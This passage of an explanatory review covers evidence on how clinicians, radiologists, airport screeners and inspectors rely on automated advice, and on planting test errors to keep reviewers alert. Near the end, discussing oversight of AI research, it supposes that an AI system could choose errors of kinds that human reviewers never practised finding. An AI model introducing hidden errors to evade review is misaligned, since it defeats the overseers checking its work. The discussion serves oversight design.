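The larger benefit may have come from how the AI presented its analysis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested an ordinary chatbot with the same vignettes and scoring and found no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues credit their customised version for the difference, but doctors had also had time to get used to chatbots. In the earlier trial, 32% of doctors were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the later one.

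### Software that stays silent until it finds a problem

Busy doctors may not have time to paste each case into a chatbot. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, found that clinicians used a language model in only about 60% of visits when they had to click a button for its advice. Penda replaced that system with AI Consult, which checks every visit in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

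Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician reads and acknowledges it. The clinician still makes the decision.

This doctor-first design applies friction selectively, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested, by interrupting only when the software detects a serious problem. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in a patient's history, so Penda made the rule more lenient to keep clinicians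 from ignoring the alerts.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult software. Independent physicians who reviewed records found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits in which the software's initial response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

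Staff at Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, carried out the study. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. Software that asks for missing details will produce fuller records, which may look like better care even if the treatment is the same. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

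*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same chain that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't.

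After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If a clinic like that saw sicker patients, the raw figures would make the software look worse than it was. But the adjusted result was not statistically significant either, so the true effect could be anything from a useful benefit to a slight harm.

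Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians with AI Consult and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Yet the trial found no improvement in correct antibiotic prescribing or in avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs. Better records may not have led to better treatment, or the effect on patients may have been too small to detect when so few treatments failed. Detecting a modest benefit in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

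### What clinicians did with the alerts

The benefit may have been hard to find partly because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice in red alerts. Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of these alerts. The experts rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or definitely unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

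The experts had doubts about only 82 alerts altogether, so at least 634 of those 716 responses must have been to advice they approved of. Most of these clinicians had presumably ignored some or all of the good advice. In the vignette trials with planted errors, the danger was that doctors would believe a wrong answer, but in the clinics the more common problem was under-reliance, even though clinicians had to acknowledge the alert before they could continue. Acting on advice may mean ordering another test or changing a plan the patient has already heard, which is harder than acknowledging an alert.

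Reviewing alerts can't reveal the cases in which the software was wrongly silent. A clinician who sees a green tick may take it as approval and stop looking, which would be an error of omission. Consistent with this worry, clinicians with AI Consult identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%). But the trial compared many outcomes, so one unfavourable difference could be chance, and there is no evidence that green ticks caused it.

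*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA in another field trial, and also found little sign that doctors simply copied the machine. A statistical classifier did hardly better than guessing when it used doctors' notes to identify which consultations had involved PreA. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored PreA altogether.

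The vignette trials and the clinic trials are less contradictory than they look. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half the cases, while experts rated about 4% of AI Consult's red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. If each wrong recommendation lowered the score by 28 points, as it may have in the first Qazi trial, a 4% error rate would lower the average score by only about 1 point. Good advice in the other cases could easily make up for that. But complacency might lead doctors to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

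Researchers can't plant dangerous advice in real patients' care to measure over-reliance. They could count how often clinicians followed the 42 alerts that experts rated unsafe or inappropriate, but so few cases would give only a rough estimate.

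## Radiologists: deciding which cases a person should read

In experiments, radiologists have both ignored good advice, as clinicians in Nairobi often did, and accepted bad advice, as doctors did in the vignette trials. Radiology researchers have also gone furthest in asking whether a person should see the case at all.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

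| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns of this table come from readings with AI advice, so the gap between them combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, as in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. The gap therefore doesn't show how far the AI lowered radiologists' performance below their usual standard.

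A smaller study did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI failed to flag when working alone, and 39% when working with the AI. These errors of omission show harm compared with having no software, though the researchers had deliberately filled the test with cases the AI got wrong.

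### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper revised in November 2025, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether to follow up. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, and sometimes they saw probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

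CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, made them slightly more accurate.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's estimate too little weight and treating it as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

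Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a scan and puts the chance at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI also puts it at 30%. Its odds are (3/7)/(1/9), or about 3.9, times the base-rate odds. If the AI relied on evidence she hadn't seen, she should multiply her own odds by 3.9, which gives a 62% chance. If it only picked up the same shadow, she should stay at 30%, because she has already counted that evidence.

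Agarwal and colleagues estimate how much weight radiologists gave the AI with the formula

log(new odds) = b·log(AI's multiplier) + d·log(own odds).

Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d equal to 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.87. If we leave d at 1 for simplicity, the radiologist in the example multiplies her odds by 3.9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4, and ends up at 38%. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed condition, which means following up when the chance of the condition is above one in three. So the AI moves the radiologist in the example from no follow-up to follow-up without giving her any new information.

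Now suppose the AI had put the chance at 1% because of something she overlooked. She should lower her estimate to about 4%, but because she gives the AI's estimate the same low weight, hers improves only to 19%.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that this alone can't make decisions worse. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. With a weight of 1, the radiologist in the first case would have gone to 62% instead of 38%.

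### How both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists performed when the AI's advice was wrong, and anyone who gives advice some weight will do worse in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists gave the AI the right weight across all cases. So the same radiologist could give a good AI too little weight overall and still follow some of its errors.

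That can't be the whole explanation, because the drop to 19.8% is too large for people who barely used the advice. The tasks probably mattered as well. A radiologist can adopt a suggested BI-RADS category as her answer, and it may settle her choice when she is hesitating between two neighbouring categories. If she is given a probability of 30%, she still has to decide what to report.

The radiologists also had different reasons to trust the software. Those reading mammograms first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. Someone who recognised all ten as correct, and knew nothing else about the software's accuracy, could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by a standard rule for estimating a rate from a short run). It was right in only 70% of the cases that followed. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues proposed, some of what looks like automation bias may have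 been a sensible response to a misleading start. The radiologists reading chest X-rays had seen CheXpert's output for 50 example patients and figures on its accuracy, and knew that it used only the image.

A general distrust of machines doesn't explain the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This bears on the question Qazi and colleagues' trials left open. It suggests that much of the harm comes from taking confident advice under uncertainty, whoever gives it.

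The two radiology experiments differ in task, trust and design all at once, so they can't show which matters most.

### Dividing the cases instead of correcting the reader

A hospital could try to correct its radiologists, but it would have to know in which direction, and the same radiologist might need opposite corrections on the same morning.

The alternative is to leave the radiologist's habits alone and choose which cases she reads. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 X-rays and software that estimates the chance of disease for each. The hospital sorts the X-rays into three bands and measures how often each way of working gives the right answer.

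| AI's estimate | X-rays | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| 10% to 80% | 300 | 65% | 80% | 76% |
| Above 80% | 100 | 95% | 88% | 91% |

The AI alone would make 122 errors (12 + 105 + 5), and the radiologist alone would make 114 (42 + 60 + 12). With the AI's estimate for every case, she would still make 111. If the AI decided the top and bottom bands and the radiologist read the middle one without help, they would make 77 errors (12 + 60 + 5), and she would read 300 X-rays instead of 1,000.

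Counting all errors equally makes this decision look easier than it is. The AI's 12 errors in the lowest band are all patients with the disease whom it clears without anyone looking at their X-rays. Suppose the radiologist would miss only 6 of those patients, and her other 36 errors would be false alarms. She would do less harm than the AI if missing a disease were more than six times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital could have her read that band too, or lower the cutoff so that the AI clears fewer patients.

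Agarwal and colleagues did a similar calculation for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, using their experimental data and valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If missing a case cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. Even if a missed case cost far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Compared with having radiologists read everything alone, the most accurate division of cases would reduce errors and save about $5 of radiologists' time per patient.

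The calculation used existing readings and didn't test the new arrangement. A radiologist who knows that the software has removed the clear cases may read the rest differently. She might expect more disease, try harder, or assume that anything she receives is suspicious.

### Estimating where people add something

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method that allows for some of these reactions. The designer needs to estimate one curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people get right when they know the AI puts the chance of "yes" at x. The AI has to be calibrated, so that, for example, the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases it puts at 70%.

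If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares this with V(x). At an estimate of 90%, the AI alone is right 90% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 85% of the time, the AI should decide. At an estimate of 50%, the AI alone is no better than a coin toss, so almost any knowledge a person has is useful.

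Economists call V a sufficient statistic because the designer can find the best arrangement from V and how often the AI gives each estimate, without knowing why people make mistakes. The curve already reflects the effects of overconfidence, laziness and distrust. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it.

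The curve also shows whether to give people the AI's exact estimate or something vaguer. In Dell'Acqua's model, vagueness could help by making people work harder. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with fact-checking. They recruited 1,501 people online to judge, with estimates from GPT-4o, whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. Greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning a further $20.

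Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. Even so, more information made them more accurate. They were right about 73% of the time when the AI's estimate was 24% and 79% of the time when it was 81%, an average of 76%. If a designer mixed equal numbers of these statements and told participants that each had a 52.5% chance of being true, the curve predicts that accuracy would fall to about 63%.

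People who saw the AI's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, hardly more often than the AI alone, at 73.3%. They were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. The recommended design therefore has the AI decide on statements where its estimate falls outside that range and gives people the rest, along with its estimates.

Unlike the radiology calculation, this one was tested. The researchers used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tried all five on 2,000 new participants.

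| Who decides, and what they see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with its exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
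| People decide everything without its estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind the curve.

Once the AI had decided the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the others made almost no difference. This fits the radiology results, where the uncertain estimates did the harm. An employer who can divide the cases may therefore not need to work out how people should weigh advice. An employer who must leave every decision to a person should give some advice, and three broad levels seem to be enough.

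Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky hypothesise that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. Whether or not they are right, both groups gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, so the same division of cases suits both.

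More accurate software leaves fewer cases for people to decide. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. People would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Nobody tested these predictions in an experiment, and they assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The calculation also concerns amateurs checking facts that the software can look up, whereas a radiologist who has the patient's history may have more to add.

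### Sorting scans in the Swedish screening programme

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a cautious way of dividing cases. Normally, two radiologists there read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

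The software therefore decided how many people read a scan, not whether the woman had cancer. At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan, so this is a much smaller step than letting the software clear patients alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together these results and the trial's earlier figures.

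| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did show, as intended, that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large enough to count as stage T2 or higher (38 compared with 48).

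AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities. The same uncertainty affects the share of cancers found at screening, because the extra cancers alone would have raised it from 73.8% to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women.

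### What the trial cannot show about complacency

A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, as the readers in the eye-tracking study seemed to when the AI flagged nothing. MASAI gives some reassurance, because widespread carelessness should have produced more interval cancers, and there was no sign of that. But the trial compared two whole systems, so its totals could look good even if radiologists became less careful with low-scoring scans, because the software's marks may have helped them find more cancers in high-scoring ones.

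If a cancer appears a year after a scan that scored 2, that case alone doesn't show why it was missed. The radiologist may have relaxed because of the score, a second radiologist might have caught it, or nobody could have seen it at the time. To test the first explanation, researchers could keep the sorting the same but randomly hide the score from some of the radiologists reading low-scoring scans. If those who couldn't see it found more cancers, the score was making the others less careful.

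Hiding the score might also be better. In the fact-checking experiment, almost all of the benefit came from the sorting, and people needed to know very little about the AI's assessment of the cases they received.

### Losing the skill to work alone

Software might also change how well people work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a literature search up to August 2026, found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

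A fall of six points is large, and chance is an unlikely explanation (the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the endoscopists weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the patients examined without it once it was available may have been different. For example, endoscopists may have preferred to use it on patients more likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't rule out the effects of other changes in those months. The study also doesn't show whether the endoscopists lost skill or paid less attention when the AI was off, or whether the effect lasts.

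Even if the fall is real, the AI could still be worth using. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the rate rises by 14.4 points with the AI and falls by 6 points without it, a clinic finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the AI in more than about 29% of procedures (6/20.4). This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different countries with different starting rates. Patients examined without the AI would still be less likely to have an adenoma found than before the clinic adopted it.

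Letting software handle the clear scans and leaving the uncertain ones to a radiologist might protect her skills better than having the software assist with every scan, because she would keep practising without help. But she would see few ordinary scans, and a trainee may need hundreds of those to learn what normal looks like. A hospital could give each radiologist a random sample of the clear scans to read unaided, which would keep up her practice, check the software's decisions and show whether her accuracy was slipping.

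If clear cases were removed, cancers would also make up a larger share of the scans the radiologist reads. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer to find, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

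## Airport screeners and inspectors: keeping attention on rare faults

An airport screener may inspect X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a real bomb, yet she has to recognise one if it ever comes through. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed how hard this is by asking people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that nothing was there when tools were rare.

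People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it grows as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

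Experience doesn't prevent people from missing rare faults. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them read the same scans in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed fewer.

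### Why people miss what they rarely see

Someone who expects to find nothing may stop looking sooner, or may want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Wanting stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a dark shape is 50 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with that shape has a 98% chance of containing one (50/51). If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the chance is 34% (50/149). A screener who only wanted to be right as often as possible would stop the bag in the first case and pass it in the second. An airport would want her to stop it in both cases, because missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag for nothing.

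Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in reluctance, so the true effect may be weaker than the published average. Reluctance increased more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed there had been nothing to find.

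*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. Someone whose mind has wandered might miss even an obvious target, so requiring less evidence to report a target would not help.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

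*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that came closer to using a rubric. The researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, because people had to make a real judgement about every display. But at an airport, screeners would have to pick out a suspicious object in every bag. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. A rubric could fail in the same way if its criteria make people look carefully but it ends with a question they almost always answer "no".

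Bursts of frequent targets also helped professional screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners inspected five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again. This result doesn't show whether the benefit would last for weeks.

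### Why a better machine makes checking harder

A machine that catches most faults leaves fewer for the person who checks after it. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 circuit boards and 100 have a fault. An inspector working alone checks about 100 boards for every faulty one. If a machine marks 90 of the faulty boards, only about one in a thousand of the unmarked boards has a fault. If a better machine marks 99, only about one in ten thousand does. The inspector then has less reason to expect a fault and is more likely to miss the one that remains.

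The factory may still be better off. If the inspector missed 30 faults working alone, the better machine would let at most one through, even if she never looked. But it would then be paying for a check that achieves almost nothing.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved, so the researchers could track how much of each board they searched. One group worked alone. The other saw red marks on the defects a robot had supposedly found. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80.

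Participants who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time, so a manager who tracked only those measures would have missed the difference. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot still searched the images but paid less attention to what they saw.

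The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That figure appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test using the same statistic would give about 0.07. The robot also did more good than harm. People working alone found about 80% of all defects, or roughly 19 of the 24 in the last set. The robot marked 19 and participants found another 3.3, for a total of about 22 if nobody removed a correct mark.

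People also make less effort when they check after a reliable colleague. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment on the quality of chemical products in which people who checked after an almost perfect human partner checked less over time and missed more defects than people working alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research did not find this effect when the partner was moderately reliable, and a poor partner could even make people try harder.

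In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people carried out several flight-simulation tasks while software monitored the instruments. They missed far more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This problem did not appear when monitoring was their only task, which fits the later finding that complacency arises when other work competes for attention. Making good software less reliable to keep people alert would not be worthwhile, but an employer can plant errors for that purpose without making the software worse.

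### How airports plant weapons

Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales trace the technique's principles to suggestions that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964 for people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a common version of threat image projection. The software takes a threat from a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs and adds it to the image of a randomly selected bag. It chooses a position and angle, then adjusts the colour and brightness to allow for the objects the threat overlaps. In Britain, QinetiQ creates and manages the set of images used for cabin baggage, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection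 (TIP)*.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three kinds of message that give the screener immediate feedback. One appears when she detects a planted image, another when she fails to detect one within the time allowed, and the third when she reports a threat in a bag that has no planted image but might contain a real weapon.

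The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons she detects. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test on X-ray images before resuming work. Becker and colleagues report that American screeners must also retrain if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

Planting weapons therefore counters both complacency and moral hazard. It makes weapons less rare, so the screener has reason to expect one, and it lets her employer observe whether she is taking care. Without planted weapons, a careless screener could go undetected for an entire career, because real weapons almost never appear. Missed defects exposed the inattentive inspectors in the circuit-board experiment, whereas the time and clicks that Dell'Acqua used to measure recruiters' effort would not have.

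Paying people more for finding rare targets may not fully make up for how seldom those targets appear. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

Judging screeners fairly by their hit rates requires a large sample. Suppose a screener detects 88% of planted weapons in the long run, the average at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. If she sees 50 in a month, her score could easily fall anywhere between 79% and 97% by chance. With 400, the range would narrow to about 85% to 91%. An airport that required a score of at least 80% and tested screeners on only 50 images would sometimes retrain a good screener.

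### Does planting weapons help people find real ones?

Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students searching for letters. In one experiment, 81 participants looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. In one block, the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials. For each participant, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other.

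| Share of targets found in ordinary trials | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and people became no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that planting a T often made people look first at shapes that resembled a T, which may explain the result. An airport that planted mainly guns might therefore make screeners better at finding guns without helping them find an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Becker and colleagues think planting varied weapons might make people more alert to weapons in general, but they didn't test this.

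These experiments also planted targets at a high rate. In the block with planted targets, a quarter of the trials contained one, which raised the overall share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%. A busy airport could not put a fictional weapon in every fourth bag, and planting fewer might help less.

Planted targets improved detection even without feedback on which trials were planted, but participants who received that feedback did better overall. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes rare targets harder to find. The two results are compatible because feedback on every bag reminds a screener that weapons almost never appear, while feedback on planted weapons alone reminds her that they do.

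Evidence from airports is harder to judge. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, relative to airports that hadn't. Other differences between the airports could have contributed, and outsiders can't easily check because performance data are classified.

In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, over having two people screen each case. Test cases may still be useful, because a second reader is expensive and sets a demanding standard for comparison.

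### Fakes, false alarms and resentment

If planted weapons look unrealistic, a screener might learn to spot the fakes instead of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from their airport that contained planted weapons. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

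Images looked unrealistic much more often for loose items in trays (65%) than for bags (8%). Inserting more of the weapon images into bags would help, but Riz à Porta and colleagues warn against excluding trays, because screeners might stop paying attention to them. Airports could also combine images of weapons and bags in advance and check each one, but this works only where screeners can't see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match.

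Unrealistic weapons should be easier to find, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons a screener would catch. It can still show which screeners are better at the job, since those with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test.

If planted weapons mainly make screeners more willing to report a threat, they will also raise more false alarms over harmless objects. A rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would mean searching another 100 bags in every 10,000. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise, but their letters were so easy to tell apart that false alarms hardly ever occurred. The earlier bursts of common targets did cause more false alarms.

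The little evidence available suggests that screeners don't resent hidden tests. Those in the research by Catchpole and colleagues said that planted weapons made the job more engaging. Staff might still reasonably resent a test that can take them off duty, particularly if some of the images look absurd. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect more realistic images would make screeners take their scores more seriously.

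### Planting errors in the work of AI

The same method could test people who review AI output, and Bengio and colleagues list "reliance drills" among the proposed remedies for automation bias. Few trials seem to have been done in everyday work. Researchers have often planted errors in AI advice, as Qazi and colleagues did with ChatGPT's diagnoses, but they did so to measure over-reliance, not to test whether regular planted errors keep reviewers alert over months.

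Recent work on the subject is mostly proposals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concerns companies where AI monitors already do most of the checking of AI research and pass suspected problems to human reviewers. It suggests measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

That combined figure can hide a decline in human performance. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and people catch 5 of the other 10, 5% get through. If the monitors then catch 95 and people catch none, 5% still get through. A company would need to score its reviewers separately to see the change, and the proposal recommends focusing on them.

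*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting mistakes, such as a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test, in AI-produced research that people have already verified. Repeating the exercise would show whether reviewers were losing their skill. This is riskier than the airport exercise, where the fictional weapon exists only on the screen, because someone would have to remove every planted error before the research was finished.

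The results would also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, much as Becker's participants improved only on letters they had seen in planted trials. This matters more if an AI system could choose which errors to introduce, because it could favour kinds that reviewers had never practised finding. The proposal's model leaves out this possibility.

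## The surgical safety checklist

Operating teams sometimes skip a step that everyone in the room knows about, such as giving an antibiotic before the first cut. This is a simpler mistake than an airport screener's failure to notice something unexpected. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist to catch skipped steps. The checklist involves no scoring, so it isn't a structured decision rubric.

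In WHO's implementation manual (2009), one person, often a nurse, coordinates the checklist and asks the team its questions aloud at three pauses.

| Pause | Who speaks | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | Coordinator, anaesthetist and, if possible, the patient | Identity, operation, site and consent; site marked; anaesthetic equipment and drugs checked; oxygen monitor working; allergies; difficult airway; risk of heavy bleeding |
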